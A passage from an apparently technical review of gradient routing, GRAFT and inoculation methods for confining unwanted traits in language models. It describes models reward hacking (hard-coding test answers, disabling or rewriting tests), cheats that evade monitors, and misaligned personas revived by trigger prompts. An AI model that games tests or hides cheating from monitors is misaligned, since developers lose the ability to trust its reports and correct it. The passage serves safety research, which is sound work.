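or about 0.7%. Filtering always has a leakage of 100% under this definition, because a filtered model is simply an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unflagged.

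These figures are very low, but leakage measured in tokens will usually look smaller than leakage measured in ability, because a model learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in Spanish text beyond 1,000 tokens lowered the loss by the same amount, a model with 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of 144 million, would make 58% of the improvement that the full 144 million could bring. The real curve may have a different shape.

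The measure also averages loss over all Spanish text, so it can't show whether the model has kept one part of the language, such as common phrases, and lost the rest. Leakage may also look smaller than it is because the researchers didn't correct for artificially low token probabilities after ablation, as they did elsewhere. Any general damage from routing may have the same effect, since the ordinary models used for comparison were undamaged.

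Another weakness is that the token count depends on a single reference curve, which joins the ordinary models with straight lines. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss between two training runs would greatly change the token count.

One flaw could instead make 0.7% an overestimate of the unflagged stories' contribution. In this experiment, labelled Spanish text also updated the embeddings, which stay in the model after ablation. The 965,000 equivalent tokens may therefore include some learning from the labelled 80%, but the calculation divides them only by the unlabelled 20%.

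The exact percentage is thus hard to trust. The ranking is safer, because routing also beat filtering when the researchers did apply the correction.

### Why leakage fell in larger models

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with 8 to 64 million parameters and found that leakage fell consistently as model size increased. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, which found that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If both trends continued, larger models would need ever more accurate filters, while routing would tolerate errors better.

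Several other things changed along with model size. The shares in the table follow from the published sizes of the models' layers.

| Parameters | Training steps | Removable share of MLP neurons | Embeddings as a share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 3,989 | 12.5% | 83% |
| 18 million | 9,204 | 6.3% | 72% |
| 34 million | 17,484 | 4.2% | 57% |
| 64 million | 33,120 | 3.1% | 40% |

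The module always had 64 neurons and one attention head per layer, so its share of each layer shrank as the models grew. That alone would more likely hide the trend than create it, since a relatively smaller module should absorb unflagged Spanish less well. But the experiment didn't test modules that grow in proportion to the model.

The embeddings are a more likely confounder. All the labelled Spanish text could update them, and they made up most of the smallest model but less than half of the largest. Leakage may therefore have fallen with model size partly because this text could update a smaller share of the network.

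The larger models also trained for longer. The largest took about eight times as many steps as the smallest, with the same batch size, so it trained on roughly eight times as much unflagged Spanish at any given error rate. Leakage would therefore have fallen about eightfold even if the equivalent number of leaked tokens had been the same at every size. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only very small models over an eightfold range of sizes, and it doesn't establish that size itself makes absorption stronger.

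### GRAM with half of its labels

Roland and colleagues tested missing labels in a larger model and on more realistic text. They used the 800-million-parameter model and the four restricted domains from their main experiment, but labelled only half of the training data. On unlabelled batches, GRAM ran and updated the core and every module. Filtering and LoRA had to treat those batches as general text, so they trained the shared parameters on any restricted material in them.

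GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, with a margin of error of about 0.01 for each method. A lower ratio means better removal. GRAM also stayed competitive on general text.

GRAM's core may have learned from more of the restricted batches than the filtered model did. If the auxiliary spread was 0.5, as in the main experiment, the core learned from all the unlabelled restricted batches and about half of the labelled ones, or about 75% of the total. The filtered model learned from only the unlabelled 50%. Yet GRAM's core, when run alone, was much worse than the filtered model at the removed domains, which is strong evidence that the modules absorbed a large part of what GRAM learned from the restricted text.

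The core may still have learned more than its loss suggests. GRAM ran the core alone on most of the labelled general text, so the core had to handle general text without the modules. It never ran alone on restricted text during training. The core may therefore have come to depend on the modules in the restricted domains, and might hold knowledge that it cannot use without them. A relearning test on the half-labelled models would help to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but say that this explanation still needs direct investigation.

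### Looking for absorption in the gradients

If absorption happens, an unflagged example should mainly change the module. Shilov and colleagues checked this in the bilingual model by running English and Spanish test stories through it without masks. For each story, they calculated the relative gradient norm, the size of the gradient on a group of parameters divided by the size of those parameters.

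Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the kept parameters, and English stories did the reverse. Spanish also produced far larger gradients in the module than English did. In the kept parameters, however, English produced only slightly larger gradients than Spanish, although Spanish should have produced little gradient there if the module had absorbed it.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter more than their size. This is plausible, because large gradients can cancel out. If one Spanish story pushes a weight up by 1 and the next pushes it down by 1, each gradient has a size of 1, but the weight ends up where it started.

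Dividing by parameter size also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the kept parameters have a total size of 100 and the module a size of 10. A relative gradient of 1% on the kept parameters is an absolute gradient of 1, while a relative gradient of 5% on the module is an absolute gradient of 0.5. The module would appear to respond five times as strongly even though its absolute gradient is half as large.

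The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels. The test shows how a fully trained, specialised module responds to Spanish, but leakage is most likely early in training, before the module has specialised, and when many labels are missing.

The formula for interference between tasks suggests a more direct test. After a small step of size η on an unflagged Spanish story, the ablated model's loss on Spanish changes by about

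−η × (kept gradient with the module on · kept gradient with the module off)

The first gradient is the update that the story causes in the kept parameters. The second is the update that would help the ablated model predict Spanish. If their product, averaged over many stories and points in training, were close to zero, the ablated model would be learning almost nothing from unflagged Spanish, however large the individual gradients were.

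The evidence is weaker still in reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues report that in exploratory experiments with small environments, gradient sizes did not separate strongly between GRAFT's two adapters. This does not directly contradict the bilingual result, because the experiments differed in many ways. For example, GRAFT's two adapters are equal in size, whereas the bilingual model's module was a small part of each layer. But it does mean that good results after ablation do not by themselves prove absorption in the narrow sense, since inoculation could also explain them.

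### Random errors and systematic blind spots

The story and bilingual experiments withheld labels at random. This is close to the best case for absorption, because the model can learn the same thing from flagged and unflagged examples. A feature the module learns from a flagged Spanish story will work just as well on an unflagged one. Spanish is also very easy to recognise, often from a single word, so the removable neurons can learn to respond to Spanish and not to English.

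A real monitor usually makes systematic errors, reliably catching some kinds of example and always missing others. The module may therefore never learn the features it needs to absorb the missed kinds. Ward and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier research on routing in the same way, and their reinforcement learning experiments use monitors that consistently miss the same kinds of example.

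One set of runs combined these blind spots with random errors. A small model with 135 million parameters was trained in six toy environments, where the monitor flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the cheats it could detect. Routing led to less cheating than a reward penalty at every level. At 10%, it often still reduced cheating considerably, but the model was also often worse at the wanted task.

By comparison, the routed model in the addition environment cheated about 60% of the time after the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable cheats. About a fifth of the initial cheats were still detectable after the swap, so the monitor could flag a larger share than it did in the 10% runs. The comparison is loose because the result at 10% varied between environments, but it suggests that which examples a monitor misses can matter more than how many it misses.

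Of the pretraining experiments, the virology model comes closest to testing a systematic blind spot in the labels, since its 20-word list always missed the same words. Wikipedia's topic labels had a similar weakness because they consistently missed biology in medical articles. In both cases, the missed text appeared alongside flagged words or closely resembled flagged articles, so the module had a good chance of learning relevant features. A harder version of the bilingual test would leave every Spanish story about animals unflagged, then measure how well the ablated model predicts Spanish animal stories specifically.

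## Reinforcement learning experiments that confine reward hacking

In pretraining, the data does not depend on what the model learns, so a Spanish story that the labels miss appears only as often as the dataset contains it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a cheat that earns a reward appears more often in later attempts. Ward and colleagues point out that what the kept parameters learn from undetected cheats depends on how often the cheats occur and how much each one changes those parameters.

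During routing, the full model generates most of the attempts, with the removable module switched on. If it settles on a cheat that the monitor catches, few undetected cheats train the kept parameters. But if it cheats on every attempt, there are no honest solutions to train the kept parameters on, so they cannot learn the intended task.

### A gridworld with limited supervision

Cloud and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2024, using a small agent that was meant to finish on a diamond square rather than a ghost square. The routed agent earned the same reward for either. In each attempt, a random share of these squares was supervised, meaning training could use their type to route the updates. The agent could see which squares were supervised, so it could learn to behave well only on those.

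Penalising supervised ghosts made the agent avoid them, but it walked to unsupervised ghosts that were closer than the diamond. Discarding the attempts with an unknown outcome did not work either, because below 40% supervision the agent failed to learn the shortest route to the diamond, however long it trained. The routed agent's diamond expert did about as well with 5% supervision as the alternatives did with 30%.

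Cloud and colleagues also tried an idealised filter that could see every outcome, which the rules of the task do not allow. At 10% supervision, the agent trained with this filter needed three to four times as many training steps to reach the routed agent's level, but its final score was about 0.2 higher, on a scale where a diamond is worth 1. Deleting the routed agent's ghost expert removed its tendency to seek ghosts but did not teach it to avoid them, so the remaining diamond expert lost points by walking into any ghost on the shortest path to the diamond.

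Cloud and colleagues expect a related problem whenever a developer removes a tendency. After ablation, the rest of the network has to act in situations that the deleted part used to control, without having been trained for them. More training could help, but it could also change the model's tendencies again.

### GRAFT in the arithmetic game

GRAFT's main test used the arithmetic game, in which a model can return an honest solution or tamper with the problem or its test. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues designed the game in *Countdown-Code* (2026) so that researchers can check exactly whether a rewarded answer is correct. Only two of the eight models they trained directly on the game learned to cheat. Qwen3-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues later used, learned to cheat only after it was fine-tuned on examples, about 1.2% of which were cheats.

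Cheating is therefore not inevitable in this game. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which a reward penalty leads to undetected cheating. Their results show what routing can do when a penalty fails in this way, but they did not measure how often that happens in practice.

Eight models were trained with GRAFT and three with each alternative, for 200 steps. The monitor detected only tests that the model had rewritten to pass trivially. Qwen3-8B cheated on 4.7% of attempts before training and about 26% after training with a reward penalty. The GRAFT models cheated on 1.6% after ablation, less than Qwen3-8B did before training. Models trained with the same two adapters but no routing cheated on about 22%, so adding a second adapter does not explain GRAFT's result.

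Even with an adapter removed, the GRAFT models also got much better at the honest task. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, they solved 79.2% of problems, up from 60.2%. The paper's text gives the gain as about 16 percentage points, but the reported averages differ by 19. The larger figure is probably safer because it comes directly from those averages, and the standard error for the GRAFT models was only one point.

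A developer would not see most of the cheating that remained under a penalty. Ward and colleagues simulated this by scoring each model on the information a developer would have:

score = reward − 2 × rate of detected cheating

Leaving out the GRAFT models, the highest score went to a model trained with a penalty. It actually cheated on 28% of its attempts.

### Preempted exploration

Ward and colleagues suggest that GRAFT worked in this game partly because the undetected kinds of cheat never emerged, an effect they call preempted exploration. The full model learned to cheat with tests that always pass, which earned full reward. A subtler cheat could not earn more, so training put little pressure on the model to switch. As a result, the kept adapter had almost no undetected cheating to learn from.

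This protection depends heavily on undetected cheats being rare. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains 14 detected cheats, one undetected cheat and one honest failure. Each cheat earns 1 and the failure earns 0, so the undetected cheat scores only 1/16 above the group average. But GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, so the kept adapter learns only from comparing the undetected cheat with the failure. Their average is 1/2, so the cheat now scores 1/2 above average, which is eight times as much. Undetected cheats can therefore push the kept adapter strongly when they occur.

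Models seem to settle on one kind of cheat. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a model with seven billion parameters cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by disabling the test. A model with three billion parameters cheated on 61%, always by changing the target number. Only the larger model had seen examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference in method.

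A cheat also has to occur before a reward can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether models learn to exploit AI judges that grade their answers. One model that had not first trained on examples of the exploits produced only five answers of those kinds in 76,800 attempts, and exploitation never became common.

The arithmetic game demonstrates confinement for detected cheats, since the full model learned them and deleting the removable adapter took them away. It demonstrates little more than avoidance for undetected cheats. The full model hardly produced any, so whether the kept adapter would have learned from them can't be inferred from the low rate after ablation.

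The distinction may not matter to a developer who releases the model straight after ablation, but it matters if the available loopholes change. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers copied a model partway through training, after it had learned to cheat. When they blocked two of three kinds of exploit and continued training, the model's cheating shifted to whichever kind still earned a reward.

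A developer using GRAFT could cause the same shift by repairing the loophole that the monitor catches. Such repairs are normally good practice, but here the detected cheat keeps the full model from exploring others. More reinforcement learning after ablation carries a similar risk if the task still has loopholes, because the detected cheat is no longer an established habit.

### Six toy tasks

A better test of confinement is a task in which the full model keeps producing undetected cheats. Ward and colleagues built six small tasks for SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model. Each task rewards a cheat on some prompts and has a monitor that misses some forms of that cheat. The last column of the table is derived from the cheating rates they report for the start of training.

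| Wanted task | Rewarded cheat | Forms the monitor misses | Share missed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more often | Repeats with other words in between | 67% |
| Add two numbers | Inserting words such as "indeed" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" | 19% |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other additions | 70% |
| Answer questions about objects | The same inserted words | Answers with only "indeed" | 80% |
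| Answer questions about cities | The same inserted words | Answers without "indeed" | 41% |
| Answer questions in a given persona | Inserting flattery | Flattery without "beautiful" | 67% |

Models trained by penalising or filtering out flagged cheats still cheated, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. Before ablation, GRAFT models also cheated, but training did not shift them towards undetected cheats. After ablation, they cheated less than models from any other method tested and did better at the intended tasks than the starting model.

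In some of these tasks, the full model produced undetected cheats throughout training. These cheats earned rewards and updated both adapters, yet the ablated model rarely cheated. Preempted exploration cannot explain this result, so it is the best evidence from reinforcement learning that the removable module can confine cheats that the monitor misses. The result does not show whether inoculation or absorption was responsible.

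The result did not hold for every monitor. Swapping the detectable and undetectable cheats led to about 60% cheating in the addition task but did little harm in the city and persona tasks. Ward and colleagues say this is because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheats in those two tasks.

The share of cheats the monitor catches at the start of training can't be the whole explanation, though. In the object task, the monitor also caught only about a fifth of the initial cheats, much as in the addition task after the swap, and GRAFT still worked. The form of cheating that training favours may matter more. Ward and colleagues had tuned each task so that, without any intervention, the model ended up cheating mostly in detectable ways. The swap probably reversed this in the addition task, so that training favoured cheats the monitor missed. A developer using a real monitor can't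 ensure that training favours detectable cheats, and may not know whether it does.

Wong and colleagues found a similar weakness in reward penalties. Simulated monitors with random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit.

Random misses were also less damaging to GRAFT, which often still reduced cheating considerably when the monitor flagged only 10% of the cheats it could detect. Those flagged cheats were about 2% of all cheats at the start in the object task and about 8% in the addition task. The comparison with a reward penalty in these runs may favour GRAFT because the researchers fixed the penalty at 2, whereas in the main comparison they had chosen 5 or 10 for four of the six tasks.

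### The need for anchor training

Leaving out anchor training reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two of the toy tasks and to below the starting model's level in a third. But in the arithmetic game, ablated models trained without it solved 77.8% of problems and cheated on 0.4%. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor training would become critical there too if training ran longer.

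The penalty on flagged cheats in the toy tasks' anchor steps makes it harder to credit routing alone with the results. In a variant, the only anchors were prompts on which cheating earned no reward. The ablated GRAFT models then did not cheat, even with 16 ordinary attempts for each anchor attempt. Penalised models still cheated in five of the tasks when half of their attempts came from the same anchor prompts. This is good evidence that routing limits cheating, but weaker evidence that it helps a model learn the wanted task, because the models also learned that task from the anchor prompts.

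In some toy tasks, the ablated model's cheating fell only after the full model's reward had levelled off. A developer who stopped training as soon as the reward stopped rising might therefore release a model that still cheated.

### Cheating on other coding tasks

Ward and colleagues also tested the models from the arithmetic game on programming problems from LeetCode and from HumanEval, a standard set of short problems. They adapted both sets so that a model could cheat. The table gives percentages. For HumanEval, "solved" means passing every test, and for LeetCode it is the average share of hidden tests passed. Each cheating rate in the last three rows is the sum of the rates for the separate kinds of cheat that the researchers counted.

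| Model | HumanEval: cheating | HumanEval: solved | LeetCode: cheating | LeetCode: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| GRAFT before ablation | 8.7 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT after ablation | 1.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 31.3 |
| Reward penalty | 7.4 | 70.7 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| No intervention | 29.2 | 44.6 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| Anchor problems only | 0.7 | 75.1 | 8.8 | 46.4 |

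Cheating learned in the arithmetic game spread to both sets, and deleting the removable adapter reduced it to roughly the starting model's rate. On LeetCode, the full model mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers to visible tests. This cheat is impossible in the arithmetic game, so the removable adapter had apparently learned a broader tendency to cheat. However, the starting model already cheated this way on 8.8% of LeetCode attempts, so the adapter may have strengthened an existing behaviour rather than created a new one.

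How far cheating spread also varied between runs and depended on the prompt. On LeetCode, the full model's cheating rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the eight runs. The researchers tried five prompts that looked less like those of the arithmetic game. With one, which showed the tests but did not let the model edit them, the full model still cheated far more than the starting model (40.6% against 12.3%). With the other four, its cheating rate was within about two points of the starting model's, so there was little extra cheating to remove. Ablation lowered performance on the wanted task by three to seven points with these four prompts, which suggests that the removable adapter also held useful skills.

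The anchor problems came from LeetCode, and a model trained only on them did better than GRAFT on both sets without extra cheating. GRAFT's gains on those sets may therefore come partly from the anchor steps, so they are not good evidence that honest skill at the arithmetic game transfers to other programming.

### When cheating crowds out the wanted task

GRAFT's main weakness comes from letting the full model keep its rewards for cheating. In the usual version of the sorting task, an instruction about the output format appears only on prompts where cheating is not rewarded, so the model can easily distinguish them from the others. When Ward and colleagues removed this instruction and left only a subtle difference in the order of the numbers, the model copied the list unsorted on every kind of prompt. It produced no honest attempts for training to reinforce, and the kept adapter did not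 learn to sort.

A reward penalty did slightly better because it reduced the reward for detected cheats, which left more prompts on which the model had an incentive to learn to sort. GRAFT does not change the reward, so it cannot restore that incentive by itself. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same problem in the arithmetic game, where some models abandoned correct solutions once they had learned to cheat.

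One remedy is to include problems on which cheating does not increase the reward. When Ward and colleagues made cheating impossible on half of the arithmetic prompts, and told the model so in those prompts, every method reached about the same level on the honest task. Easier problems may also help, because honest attempts succeed on them more often. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, all unmonitored runs on the hardest set of problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

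When half the prompts were closed to cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both cheating and honest performance. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable or even wanted, then removes this instruction. It is much simpler than GRAFT because it needs neither a monitor nor extra adapters. GRAFT did better when every prompt allowed cheating, but part of that lead may come from tuning. The researchers chose a learning rate specifically for GRAFT, whereas inoculation prompting used the rate chosen for ordinary training.

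Inoculation prompting has had mixed results in other reinforcement learning experiments. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that it suppressed cheating only partially and inconsistently, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also describes its protection in reinforcement learning as partial. Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but it held back honest solving early in training. Inoculation prompting may therefore match GRAFT only in the arithmetic game.

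Khalifa and colleagues had better results with reward penalties, which reduced cheating to below 20% while honest solving continued to improve. Their penalty applied to every cheat, because cheating in their game requires editing a file in a way that a program can detect. This suggests that a developer who can detect every cheat has little need for routing during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues got the best honest performance by removing cheats from the fine-tuning examples beforehand, after which the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning.

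### Routing without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some of the cheats. Ward and colleagues mention a 2026 blog post that tried to do without a monitor by using a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to some concept. The vector was the average difference between the activations for cheating and honest solutions, calculated from about 20 pairs of examples. The examples did not come from the training run, so nobody had to label the model's own attempts.

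The first plan was to use the vector as a monitor and route any attempt that pointed strongly towards cheating. In a quick trial with a four-billion-parameter model, this reduced cheating after ablation from 32% to zero, but a vector for vampires versus werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the experiment had mixed in cheats written by another model, while the honest solutions came from the model in training. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources, so the trial did not show that the vector detected cheating.

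The vectors were poor classifiers when all the attempts came from the model in training. None that worked without labels scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 measure that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms.

The next experiment used the same idea to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, so that one already made the model more likely to cheat. Every training attempt then updated both adapters, with no monitor and no masks. Removing the adapter that favoured cheating reduced the share of test attempts on which the model cheated from 53% to 19.5%, a relative drop of 63%.

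A control experiment reversed the two starting directions, so that the adapter inclined towards cheating was kept. The remaining model still cheated on only 22% of attempts. It solved 15% of the problems honestly, compared with 17% for the intended version. Most of the drop in cheating may therefore have come from removing half of the trained parameters, regardless of which half. With only 30 training steps and 32 test prompts, the experiment was too small to establish that the starting direction made a difference.

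## Fine-tuning experiments that confine unwanted traits

In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples are fixed, so the model cannot avoid training on undetected cheats by settling on a detected one. If the kept parameters still learn little from unlabelled bad examples, the reason must be how those examples change the weights.

### Supplying the trait during training

The simplest reason this confinement can work is inoculation. During training, the developer adds something temporary that makes the model show the unwanted trait, such as an instruction in the prompt, a vector added to the model's activations, or an adapter. Examples of the trait then cause little error, so training on them changes the kept parameters less. The developer removes the temporary part after training.

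*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this approach that uses an adapter. The aim was to fine-tune a chat model on data containing harmful answers without making the model harmful. The researchers first trained a LoRA adapter, which they called a security vector, on 100 harmful answers. They then froze the adapter and left it switched on while they fine-tuned the model's own weights. After training, they switched the adapter off.

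Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful answers led the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to give maximally harmful responses to 55% of harmful requests, as rated by another model. With the security vector switched on during training, the figure was 0%. When the data also contained facts about 100 invented people, the model still learned all of them.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to small errors producing small gradients, and therefore small updates. That is probably only part of the answer, because they used the optimiser Adafactor, which, like Adam, can turn small gradients into full-sized steps. The direction of the remaining error must matter too. One model, trained on examples that presented it as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", adopted the name but still refused harmful requests. Apparently the security vector already accounted for the obedience, so the model's own weights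 learned only the name.

### Inoculation adapters

In June 2026, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, applied the idea to data in which the same examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one case, the answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn only to answer in French. Filtering out the bad examples would leave nothing to train on, and routing whole examples to a removable module would confine the French along with the bad advice. Their method has three steps:

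1. Train an adapter on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this inoculation adapter and train a second adapter beside it on the task data.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the second one.

In the French example, the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 general conversations whose answers another model had rewritten to be malicious.

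The study covered nine such setups and five model families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Other unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech and a poetic style, and other wanted ones included technical vocabulary and academic references. Riché and colleagues compared their adapters with four existing methods:

- inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait during training and drops the request afterwards;
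- preventative steering, which adds a fixed direction for the trait to the model's internal signals during training;
- concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks directions associated with the trait during training;
- a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers on neutral text.

On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted one than prompting or steering did. Two variants added gates, small trainable functions that control how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each token. The first variant preserved about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait better. The second also weakened the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter was strong. It preserved about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did, but suppressed the unwanted one only about as well as steering.

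The adapters offered the best average trade-offs, but the confidence intervals were too wide to say by how much, and results varied greatly between setups. The comparison gave the older methods some advantage, because in the four setups with emergent misalignment, the researchers reported the best of three versions of prompting and steering but trained only one inoculation adapter per setup.

Controls suggest the content of the adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, though much less than the right adapter did. It also reduced the wanted trait, which is a concern because the model may have learned both traits partly as things to do when an adapter is present.

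### A cipher that no prompt could elicit

Inoculation prompting works only if the model can show the trait when asked, which rules out a capability that the model does not have yet. Riché and colleagues tested this with a cipher. In each word, it shifts the first letter forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, the third by 9 and so on, going back to "a" after "z". "Chat", the French for "cat", becomes "jpjd". (The shift returns to zero after 20, which matters only for very long words.)

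In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 50,000 answers written in French and then encoded with a cipher. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was using the cipher. No French appeared in plain text during this training. Describing the cipher in the prompt did not enable the model to use it.

Ordinary fine-tuning slowly taught the model the cipher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of its decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this, but all three kinds of inoculation adapter did. Models trained with the adapters answered in ordinary French and did not reliably learn the cipher. This is probably because the frozen adapter, trained on about 48,000 encoded answers from another dataset, already handled the encoding, so the remaining error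 was mostly about which language to encode.

This experiment is a good demonstration of inoculation against a new capability, but a fairly easy test of it. Llama could already write French, so the task adapter only had to learn a tendency to use it. The model used the cipher poorly even without any protection.

Adapters also did better in two other setups where prompts did not elicit the trait well. In one, the trait was hate speech, which the starting model refused to write. In the other, it was sycophancy in a model without instruction training, and only the three adapter methods suppressed it even partially.

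### Traits hidden behind a trigger

A model can also appear to have lost a trait that its deployed weights still contain, because the test lacks a cue that was present in training. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If every training example carries the same prompt, even an arbitrary one, the model may learn to show the trait only when a similar prompt is present.

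In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that prompt, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for a model trained without inoculation. When tested with the prompt, it did so close to 100% of the time. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. However, when the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

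A harmless prompt can trigger misaligned answers. Another group of GPT-4.1 models learned to write insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious. They later gave misaligned answers under a prompt that called them truth-seeking, while models trained on secure code did not.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared many prompts to see what makes one act as a trigger in models that had learned harmful advice. The seven-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt, though that prompt contains an explicit request for malice. The best predictor of a prompt's effect was how closely it reproduced the model's internal state during training. That similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared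 with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the internal state causes the behaviour.

Conditionalization doesn't fully explain inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the unwanted trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the training prompt.

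Discarding an adapter should leave fewer triggers, meaning prompts that bring the trait back, than dropping an inoculation prompt, because a user can type a similar prompt but cannot reattach the adapter. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Many of these prompts brought the trait back after inoculation prompting. After training with plain inoculation adapters, none raised the trait above the original model's level. The first gated variant had a few weak triggers, and the second had several clear ones, though these were much weaker than those left by prompting. An automated search for more triggers found none that significantly raised misalignment in models trained with the plain or simpler gated adapter.

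Models still showed the trait when directly asked to after every method. They did so to some extent even after training on clean data, perhaps because fine-tuning itself weakens refusals.

The tests are encouraging for removable modules, but a trait could still appear after its module is ablated. If the remaining parameters have learned to respond to the module's signals, a prompt that happens to produce similar signals might trigger the trait. Kwon and colleagues' results make this plausible, though they studied only inoculation prompts.

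Even without inoculation, missed examples may also teach a model traits that appear mainly in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for answers in a code template. If kept parameters learn from a few missed examples of cheating among many honest ones, the model could similarly cheat rarely on average but much more often in contexts resembling the missed examples.

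A small amount of clean data can help confine an unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, started with data in which only 5% of examples lacked the trait. They repeated these clean examples until they made up 25% of the training data, gave them varied prompts that did not request the trait, and used the inoculation prompt for everything else. This reduced the trait under unrelated prompts in all six of their setups, although the models could still show it on request. Mistakenly putting bad examples in the clean group did much more damage than the reverse.

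### GRAFT on recorded coding work

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-32B with recorded coding work, half of which contained cheating. They labelled a random fifth of the cheating records, or 10% of all the data, so about 44% of the unlabelled records contained cheating. These unlabelled cheating records, except the few used for anchor training, updated both of the model's adapters.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 99 new tasks, with and without a long prompt instructing them to cheat. The cheating records were originally generated with this prompt, but the researchers had removed it from the training data.

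| Model | Tasks with cheating when told to cheat |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | About 30% |
| Perfect filtering of cheating records | About 30% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT after ablation | 0% |

The third row is the most useful control. It has the same adapters and deletion, so routing accounts for the difference between 80% and zero. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks honestly under this prompt as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

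Without the prompt, cheating rates barely differed between methods, and most were below roughly 5% of tasks. The version without routing was among these, and it also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have had good reason to release that version, even though it cheated on about four in five tasks when told to.

Each method had only one training run, and with 99 tasks, modest differences between methods could be due to chance. A gap between 80% and zero is too large to be due to chance, but another run of GRAFT might not reach exactly zero. The researchers chose the labelled records at random, so the labels did not systematically miss any kind of record.

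### Removal or an added aversion

Removing what a model learned from the records should return its cheating rate to roughly the original 30%, not to zero. Something in the training made GRAFT's model cheat less often than a model never trained on the records.

The removable module may have supplied too much cheating, and the kept adapter learned to counteract it. In the toy model of leakage, training brings r + f to 1, where r is the contribution of the kept parameters and f is that of the module. If a fixed module supplies 1.3, training lowers r to −0.3, and the model shows less of the behaviour after ablation than it did before training.

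In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) show this kind of overshoot in a language model. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers while adding a steering vector for "evil" to its internal signals. Strengthening the vector reduced the loss up to about 0.75 of its normal strength, beyond which the gradient began to push the model away from evil. The researchers mostly used a strength of 2, well past that point. After training, with the vector removed, the model's internal signals pointed less towards evil than before fine-tuning.

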